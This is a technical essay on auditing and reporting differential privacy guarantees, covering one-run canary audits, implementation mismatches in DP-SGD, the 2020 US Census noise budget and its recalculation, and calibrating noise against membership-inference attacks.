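Training hundreds of copies of a large model is infeasible. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) instead train once, flipping a separate coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. The auditor then scores all the canaries, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and skips those in between.

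Under pure ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to exceed any given threshold than if each guess were independently right with that maximum probability. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the true success rate is at least 83.6% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164) ≈ 1.6. A positive δ adds a small correction.

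An audit of an image classifier with a certified ε of 4 found a lower bound of 1.8 on ε when the attacker could see every training step. The canaries inserted for the audit reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

*Let's Ask Gauss* gets more out of one run by measuring, at every step, how far the noisy gradient points in each canary's direction and adding up these measurements over the run. The total for a canary that was left out is pure noise, while the total for one that was included also contains its clipped gradient from the steps that sampled it. Over T steps with sampling rate q and noise multiplier σ, the bell curves for these two totals are about q√T/σ standard deviations apart, the ratio that governs the guarantee in long runs with plenty of noise.

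For CIFAR-10 models with a certified ε of 8, the three generations of one-run audit compare as follows:

| One-run audit, every step visible | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | about 3.3 |
| A later version based on trade-off curves | about 4.7 |
| *Let's Ask Gauss*, 2026 | about 6.7 |

The noise and the training algorithm are the same in every row. Most of the first audit's shortfall came from the auditor's statistics, so someone relying on that audit could have wrongly concluded that more than half of the certified ε was slack. The new bound holds only if the canary's gradient always has full length, which the auditor can arrange, and the other records do not push in the same direction, which the researchers checked by experiment.

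One-run audits are weaker when the auditor sees only the final model. In *UniAud*, Liu and Xiong (2025) attribute part of this weakness to canaries interfering with one another, both in training and in the ranking. They use unrelated synthetic canaries, judge each one separately, and report that on image and language tasks this matches audits with thousands of runs. Because the model trains on data made for the audit, the result tests the training code but reveals little about the privacy of people in any real dataset. A second version audits real training data, with slightly lower accuracy.

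### How much the reported bounds depend on statistics

Modi and colleagues published their raw audit results under several reporting rules, so readers can see how much a "nearly tight" figure depends on the rule. The audit below used 1,000 models in total, with a certified ε of 10. The canary was a blank image in the MNIST data, and the attacker saw the final model.

| Conversion to ε | Threshold chosen on | Lower bound |
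|---|---|---|
| Assumes Gaussian curves | The same models | 4.01 |
| Assumes Gaussian curves | Separate models (half of the total) | 2.31 |
| Directly from the error rates | The same models | 1.44 |
| Directly from the error rates | Separate models (half of the total) | 0.89 |

If an auditor tries many thresholds and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to chance. Choosing the threshold on separate models avoids this problem but leaves fewer models for the test. Nasr and colleagues admitted in 2023 that choosing the threshold on the same models is "technically not valid", though common. Modi and colleagues say the final-model audits of 2024 and 2025 did this too, and also assumed Gaussian curves. In Modi and colleagues' own tests, using separate models often weakened the bound by a factor of three to ten.

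The Gaussian assumption can also fail. If training samples a record half the time, the output is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one shifted and one not, and no single μ describes how well an attacker can detect the record. The same can happen when the attacker sees only the last of several steps. The theorem that many small steps combine into something nearly Gaussian applies to an attacker who sees all of them.

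None of this much weakens the audits in which the attacker sees every step, because the trainer does add Gaussian noise there and the 3.6 from 2021 came directly from error rates. The figures for final models deserve more suspicion. Annamalai and De Cristofaro had 100 models on each side. With that many, even a perfect attacker could prove an ε of only about 3.3 directly from error rates, so any higher figure has to come from the assumed curve.

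### Little slack left to remove

For years, better proofs lowered a model's certified ε without any retraining. Nasr and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this "era of 'free privacy'" was over. Their strongest attacker had shown, with the usual 95% confidence, that a mechanism certified at ε = 4 had an ε of at least 3.6. At the same δ, no correct accountant could therefore certify less than 3.6 for that mechanism unless it ruled out that attacker. The bound applies to the worst case over all datasets.

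When the statistics office replaced naive composition with a lossless accountant, it added less noise, and the true ε of its counts rose from 0.05 to the certified 1. A perfect auditor could have measured the whole increase. The same happens with DP-SGD when the target ε is fixed. The audits suggest that a tight accountant's certified ε is barely above the true ε, so the noise a developer saves by adopting such an accountant had been protecting against the strongest attacker.

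In most audits, weaker attackers who can only query the final model still extract much less information than the proven ε allows, and developers have long relied on this gap. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work that trained language models at an ε of 100,000 because attacks on them seemed to fail. They reject this reasoning in general because someone may always find a stronger attack.

More precise privacy accounting of the same steps also cannot close the gap for these weaker attackers, who see only the final model. Closing it would require a proof that hiding the intermediate models protects people. Such proofs exist for some simple (convex) models but not for neural networks in general. If theorists found one for neural networks, developers who recalibrated to it would cut the noise again, which would weaken the current protection against these attackers.

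### Filtering out the canaries

Audited leakage can also move while the noise and the certified ε stay put, as it did with the outlier filter of Modi and colleagues. In most experiments, the filter ranked records by the largest single entry in their gradients and removed the top five in each class after every pass through the data. By the end of training, about 8% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10 had gone. These are the audited values for a small image network with a certified ε of 10, under the most generous reporting rule:

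| Canary | Data | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled photograph or digit | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Mislabelled photograph or digit | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

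The models lost about a percentage point of accuracy or less. (The worst case elsewhere was a shopping-data model that lost 4.6 points.)

There is good reason to think that some of this is real privacy, because a record that has left the training set contributes nothing to later updates, which leaves less of it to find. HAMP, by contrast, blurs confidence scores. When Modi and colleagues ran the label-only attack on mislabelled images, it identified 28.5% of members against HAMP and 0.95% against their filter, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Neither model had added noise in that test. They also tried to design an image that would evade the filter. At best, it survived about 17 of the 100 passes, compared with six for an unoptimised image, and it was a weaker canary to begin with.

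However, the filter removes records that stand out, and audit canaries are built to stand out. Once the canary is removed, the audit reveals very little about the 90% of records that remain. Modi and colleagues also checked ordinary MNIST records, and the measured leakage of the most exposed one they found dropped to zero with the filter. But their tests were not sensitive. For the small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 10, direct conversion with separate models for the threshold gives a bound of zero even without the filter, so a stricter audit could not have shown any improvement.

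The filter was less effective against many canaries, catching about three-quarters of 500 mislabelled images planted together. The leakage measured by a one-run audit of these images fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and the leakage measured by an audit for the presence of the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

Attackers who could set gradients directly bypassed the filter completely. In one attack, 500 identical canaries had gradients just small enough to escape removal, and the group's audited value was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another attack, the filter made leakage worse. Modi and colleagues planted 500 canaries with gradients in one direction and 600 with slightly smaller gradients in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the 500 with larger gradients and exposed the other 600, which raised the group's audited value from 4.43 to 27.26.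 Neither result violates the certificate, which covers one record at a time. Attempts to get the same effect with planted images failed because the researchers couldn't control the size of the gradients well enough.

The filter also disadvantages minorities. In a version of MNIST where colour nearly always matched the digit's class, it deleted all the images with the unusual colour, which were 0.5% of the data. When the minority made up a quarter of the data, it deleted 3% to 4% of them and about 1% of the majority. Without the filter, the minority images were more exposed, with an audited value of 1.1 for a minority canary and 0.04 for a majority one. The filter protects minorities by leaving their data out, so the model works less well for them.

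Privacy for the removed records therefore probably improved against an attacker who holds only the final model, but not against the attacker assumed in the proof. A regulator who looked only at the audited ε would see it drop from 3.7 to 0 and might well accept a much larger certified ε in return, which would be a mistake. Audits of this kind are also a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce its training data because, as shown earlier, audited ε is only weakly linked to memorisation scores.

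### When the code differs from the proof

Every accountant in this comparison computes ε for a particular procedure. If the software departs slightly from that procedure, leakage can exceed the computed ε even when the noise is exactly the required amount.

The most common mismatch is in how batches are formed. The proof for DP-SGD usually assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, which is faster, but still report the ε for random sampling. Modi and colleagues describe this as common practice without a formal basis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) names the lack of a tight analysis for shuffling as one of the main obstacles to better audits.

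An example shows how shuffling can leak more. Suppose training makes one pass through 100 batches of 100 records, with a clipping threshold of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.5. Every record except the target has a gradient of −1, and the target has a gradient of +1. The gradients in a batch without the target sum to −100. The target's batch sums to −98, or to −99 if a blank record replaces the target.

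The total for the target's batch is therefore two units away from all the others. An attacker who says "present" whenever some noisy total exceeds −97 is right in 2.3% of runs with the target and wrong in 0.003% of runs without it, a ratio of over 700. With random sampling, an attacker who knows which other records are in each batch can subtract them, and the target then shifts a total by only one unit. A test with a similar detection rate (2.6%) raises false alarms in 0.3% of runs without the target, a ratio of about 8.

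At δ = 0.00001, the shuffled run in this example has an ε of at least 10, as if the data had not been split into batches. A rough calculation for random sampling gives about 6, so a developer who shuffled the data but reported 6 would understate ε.

Such extreme data may never occur, and ordinary audits may not detect the difference between shuffled and random batches. Modi and colleagues audited both on MNIST at a nominal ε of 10. Direct conversion gave an ε of 1.37 for shuffled batches and 1.07 for random ones, but most of their other reporting rules reversed the order. Both values are too far below 10 to show whether the certificate holds.

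In May 2026, Wang, Cui and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, whereas the software releases that sum divided by a batch size. If the batch size depends on the data, dividing by it changes the scale of the noise, which can itself reveal information about the data. In one of their examples, an attacker who misses half of the members has a false positive rate below 20%, although the usual analysis implies a rate above 40%.

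The effect grows with the number of parameters, because each one provides another reading of the noise. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the dataset has 60,000 records, and the program divides by the expected batch size. One extra record then changes the scale of the noise by one part in 60,000. An attacker who knows all the other gradients could hardly tell from a single step whether the record was included, since the two cases are only about 0.02 standard deviations apart. Over 10,000 steps, the separation reaches about 2.4, which is close to no privacy.

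According to Wang and colleagues, Opacus, Meta's software library for private training, has used three divisors: the actual batch size in version 0.13, the expected size from version 0.14 to 1.4, and the expected size rounded down in version 1.5. Rounding usually hides the extra record, but at a sampling rate of 1%, going from 59,999 records to 60,000 raises the rounded batch size from 599 to 600. In a model with a million parameters, an attacker could detect that change in a single step.

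Wang and colleagues also audited four published training methods, three of them built on Opacus, and found that all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. They audited single training steps on small datasets, where one record changes the batch size most, so the results do not show how much a full-size training run leaks in practice.

The problem arises only when the divisor depends on a dataset size that is supposed to be secret. The standard proof still holds for the noisy sum, and dividing that sum by a number fixed in advance is further processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee. Dividing by the expected batch size also avoids the problem if neighbouring datasets differ by a swap, because both then have the same number of records. Developers can fix the problem by choosing the divisor without looking at the data, or by treating the dataset size as public and saying so in the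 guarantee.

Programming errors can do more harm than either mismatch. Software may clip the wrong quantity or add too little noise, and the reported ε will not change, because the accountant computes it from the settings alone. Audits are the best available check for such errors. An audited lower bound above the certified ε proves that something is wrong, and tight audits catch errors that loose ones miss. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found bugs that had escaped earlier audits, and *Let's Ask Gauss* detected violations that the older one-run methods had missed.

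## How deployed systems choose and report noise

When a better privacy accounting method becomes available, an organisation can keep its noise and report a smaller ε, or keep its ε and add less noise. The 2020 US Census is an unusually well-documented case, because the Census Bureau published its noise settings and outside researchers have recalculated the privacy guarantee.

### How the census got its noise

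Census counts determine how many House seats each state has, how legislatures redraw electoral districts, and where at least $675 billion of federal money goes each year. From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau protected people by swapping some households' records. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm it built for 2020. TopDown adds noise to counts at every level from the nation down to single blocks, then adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and the small areas add up to the large ones. A few figures, such as the total population, stay exact, and the privacy accounting leaves them out. Because the total is fixed, two datasets are neighbours if replacing one person in the first gives the second.

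During development, Abowd and colleagues found that whole-number Gaussian noise gave substantially more accurate results than geometric noise, the whole-number counterpart of Laplace noise. They adopted zCDP because its budget, ρ, suits Gaussian noise and adds up across releases.

The Census Bureau raised its privacy-loss budget to make the data more accurate. Its first four sets of demonstration data had an ε of 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing units. In April 2021, after more than 600 test runs, a policy committee raised these to 10.3 and 1.9, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The final values that June were 17.14 and 2.47. Some data users wanted nearly perfect figures for individual blocks, but the U.S. Census Bureau (2021) refused because that would have made effective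 privacy protection impossible.

Abowd and colleagues write that the committee generally tried to minimise privacy loss while meeting a minimum level of accuracy. For an agency that works this way, tighter privacy accounting would change only the reported ε.

The reported ε also depends on choices unrelated to the noise. Adding the two final ε values gives 19.61, while converting the whole redistricting budget, ρ = 2.63, in one step gives about 18.2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, even with the standard zCDP formula. Abowd and colleagues knew of a tighter conversion but chose the looser one because it lets people read δ as an upper limit on the probability that the stated ε fails to hold. They also warn that a single (ε, δ) pair is a very incomplete description of what ρ guarantees.

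### The same noise, recalculated

The Bureau's own researchers had asked whether the census was more private than its published guarantee. Su, Su and Wang (2024), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*, answered yes. They examined the noise settings of August 2022, under which the Bureau adds noise to ten groups of counts, called queries, at each of eight geographic levels. For each level they calculated the exact ε for the existing noise, and then how far the noise could fall before the exact ε reached the Bureau's figure. These are four of the eight levels, at δ = 10⁻¹¹:

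| Level | ε, Bureau's method | ε, exact | Noise variance | Variance at the Bureau's ε | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.79 | 2.47 | 68.49 | 54.19 | 20.9% |
| State | 11.07 | 10.13 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 15.1% |
| County | 5.92 | 5.33 | 16.12 | 13.28 | 17.6% |
| Block | 1.06 | 0.92 | 456.62 | 343.27 | 24.8% |

These reductions are in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the noise would shrink by less, by 8% to 13%. In a simulation with 2010 data from Pennsylvania, the mean squared error of the adjusted counts fell by about 15%.

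Almost all of the slack comes from the Bureau's conversion from ρ to ε, which it left loose on purpose. Su and colleagues instead attribute the slack to the Bureau's treatment of whole-number noise as continuous. At the national level, the ten queries have a combined ρ of 0.073, which the standard conversion turns into an ε of 2.79. The exact formula for continuous Gaussian noise gives 2.47, the same as the whole-number calculation, so treating the noise as continuous can explain very little of the slack.

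They describe the privacy after the reduction as "nearly the same", which is true only relative to the published bound. At the state level, the existing noise corresponds to a μ of 1.41 on the Gaussian scale, and the reduced noise to 1.53. The best attacker with a 1% false positive rate could then identify 21% of targets, up from 18%. Cutting the noise would weaken people's current protection, although the published ε would stay the same.

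The 2024 calculation assumed that all ten queries at a level get equal noise and that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a person. In *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, Su, Su and Wang (2026) drop both assumptions for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, a large census product covering age, sex, race and household type. Replacing a resident of Philadelphia with one of Cambridge, Massachusetts can affect 80 noisy queries along each person's chain of areas, or 160 in total. The Bureau divided the budget among the 80 queries in 43 different ways, so there are 946 pairs of divisions to check. The older method took about 1,000 hours of processor time for each division, and the new one takes half an hour. Su and colleagues repeat the earlier range of possible reductions in variance, 15.08% to 24.82%.

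The file's total budget is ρ = 4.9622, which the standard formula converts to ε = 26.34 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. That ε lets an output change an attacker's odds by a factor of up to about 275 billion. The exact formula for continuous Gaussian noise lowers ε to about 24.5, which still allows a factor of tens of billions.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* also recalculated the TopDown guarantee, in a few seconds on a laptop, and summarised it as μ = 2.702. That figure reproduces the 2024 analysis, which assumed equal noise, but in the real allocation some queries get four times as much budget as others at the same level. For Gaussian noise μ is √(2ρ), so the full budget gives a μ of about 3.15. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate could identify 79% of targets at that μ, compared with 65% at 2.702.

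The calculation assumes an extreme attacker, who knows every other record in the country and has to decide between two complete records for one person. An attacker who already knows where the target lives, and wants only the target's race, has fewer informative counts to work with. Experiments would be needed to measure how well a realistic attack does at the existing noise, and how much better it does with 15% less. The Bureau used its 600 test runs to tune the system for accuracy. The best-known attack, which Su and colleagues mention, reconstructed records for 46.5% of the population from the 2010 census, when the Bureau still relied on swapping.

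### The ban on noise

The Bureau is unlikely to use the saving in 2030. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. The agencies must now protect people by coarsening, or publishing less detail, such as age ranges instead of exact ages. As a last resort they may withhold figures. The order does not change their legal duty of confidentiality.

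According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban extends to record swapping and synthetic data but covers only new products, so the 2020 figures stand. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. It says the order responds to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. It also concedes that the permitted methods can reduce detail for small areas and groups.

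Ted argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that a ban would lead to useless data, unsafe data or both. Attacks on published tables amount to solving a system of equations, which is much easier when every figure is exact. Ted says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the known attack.

Better accounting would probably not have prevented the ban. It would have reduced the typical error by about a tenth, which demographers would have welcomed, but the figures would still have been visibly noisy.

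### One number for a whole curve

Published models have a similar reporting problem. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to 81.4% accuracy with ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001, where the unit of protection was a single training image. They used a noise multiplier of 9.4 and 2,000 steps, each sampling about a third of the images. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* recalculates this model's guarantee with a numerical accountant and finds a μ of 1.57. That corresponds to an ε of about 7.5 at the same δ under the exact Gaussian formula, so the original figure was slightly too high.

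The choice of what to report matters much more than that correction. The full trade-off curve shows that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate can identify at most 61% of members. A reader who knew only the (ε, δ) pair would have to allow for 99.95%, because the error-rate constraint lets the attacker miss as few as 90% × e^(−7.5) of members, or about one in 2,000. Some mechanism with the same ε and δ does leak that much, but this model doesn't.

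Comparing two mechanisms by a single (ε, δ) pair for each can also rank them in the wrong order. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects people better at every false positive rate than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31). At δ = 10⁻⁵, the first mechanism's ε is only about 5.7.

The paper proposes that developers report μ instead. An accountant computes the trade-off curve, and the developer then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never rises above it. The result is always a valid bound, and a smaller μ always means a stronger guarantee. To check how much the summary leaves out, the developer can compute its regret, which is the Δ-divergence between the exact curve and the reported one. The paper gives these regrets for the DeepMind model and for Laplace noise of scale 1:

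| What the developer reports | Laplace noise | DeepMind model |
|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | 3.42% | 21.70% |
| ρ (zCDP) | 4.83% | 21.80% |
| The RDP limits at every order | 3.38% | 20.80% |
| μ (Gaussian differential privacy) | 3.70% | 0.10% |
| The full privacy profile | 0 | 0 |

A reported bound overstates an attacker's best possible advantage by at most twice the regret, so a μ with a regret below 1% overstates it by at most two percentage points. The paper treats such a μ as practically complete. By contrast, the DeepMind model's (ε, δ) pair allows an advantage of almost 1, while the true limit is about 0.57.

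Reporting μ would also reveal cuts in noise that leave the reported ε unchanged. If the Census Bureau had lowered its state-level noise as far as the exact calculation allows, it could still have reported ε = 11.07 at δ = 10⁻¹¹, but μ would have risen from 1.41 to 1.53.

The proposal works best for long training runs with plenty of noise. As a rule of thumb, DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps has a regret below 1%. The rule doesn't cover runs with little noise and small batches, such as Kaissis and colleagues' baseline with σ = 0.54, so a developer would have to check the fit. For the coin-flip survey, μ overstates the risk, especially at low false positive rates, and in the paper's example the regret is 5.8%. If only a single (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ has been proved, no finite μ is guaranteed, because the mechanism might expose a record outright. In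 such cases the paper recommends publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy profile, along with the usual ε.

The conversion is easy to get wrong, even in the paper's own example. Its revised table of DeepMind's results lists μ = 1.3 for every model with ε = 8, although δ is 10⁻⁵ for some and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for others. In the paper's conversion table, ε = 8 corresponds to μ = 1.67 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and μ = 1.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The text gives μ = 1.57 for the CIFAR-10 model that the revised table lists at 1.3, and only 1.57 fits the 61% limit.

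Privacy parameters don't specify which data the guarantee covers. At ε = 8, pre-training on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, raised the accuracy of DeepMind's model on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 96.7%. The guarantee covers the CIFAR-10 images but not the ImageNet ones. As is common for published models, the results table lists accuracy at each ε but not the success rate of any attack, so it doesn't show how much more the model leaks in practice at ε = 8 than at ε = 1.

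### Choosing the noise from the attack

A developer who cares about a particular attack can start from a limit on its success, as *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* proposed in 2024. In October 2026, *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* reduced this to a single formula for training in which each record enters one random step per epoch. The developer chooses λ, the largest acceptable membership advantage. For E epochs of M steps and a λ of at most 1/2, the noise multiplier is

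σ = 1 / √( ln(1 + M·((1 + 4λ²)^(1/E) − 1)) ).

The formula is the paper's limit on attack accuracy solved for σ. Suppose a hospital wants no attacker who starts from a 50% suspicion to be right more than 55% of the time. Accuracy is 1/2 + λ/2, so λ is 0.1 and 4λ² is 0.04. With 10 epochs of 100 steps:

1. The tenth root of 1.04, minus 1, is 0.00393.
2. Multiplying by 100 steps gives 0.393.
3. The logarithm of 1.393 is 0.331.
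4. One divided by the square root of 0.331 is 1.74.

The hospital therefore trains with a noise multiplier (σ) of 1.74. Setting the noise through ε instead would require a σ of about 5.2, or three times as much noise, according to the Gaussian approximation for long runs.

The formula itself still overestimates the noise needed. The paper also derives the attacker's exact worst-case advantage, and calibrating to that reduced the noise by 13.0% to 20.2% in its main experiments, which raised the models' average accuracy by 0.43 to 2.38 percentage points. Finding the exact σ takes about ten seconds, and certifying it takes minutes. No accountant that uses only M, E and σ can certify a smaller σ for the same limit.

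The guarantee holds only if the developer pads the dataset with blank records to a publicly known size and divides each noisy sum by a publicly known batch size, which avoids the leak through the divisor that Wang and colleagues found. The model also cannot use batch normalisation, which mixes information from different records in a batch. The settings, including the learning rate, must not depend on the data.

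The limit also protects poorly against an attacker who makes only a few confident guesses, because a λ of 0.1 alone permits a true positive rate of 11% at a false positive rate of 1%. A hospital worried about such guesses would need to limit the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and calibrate the noise to the full trade-off curve.
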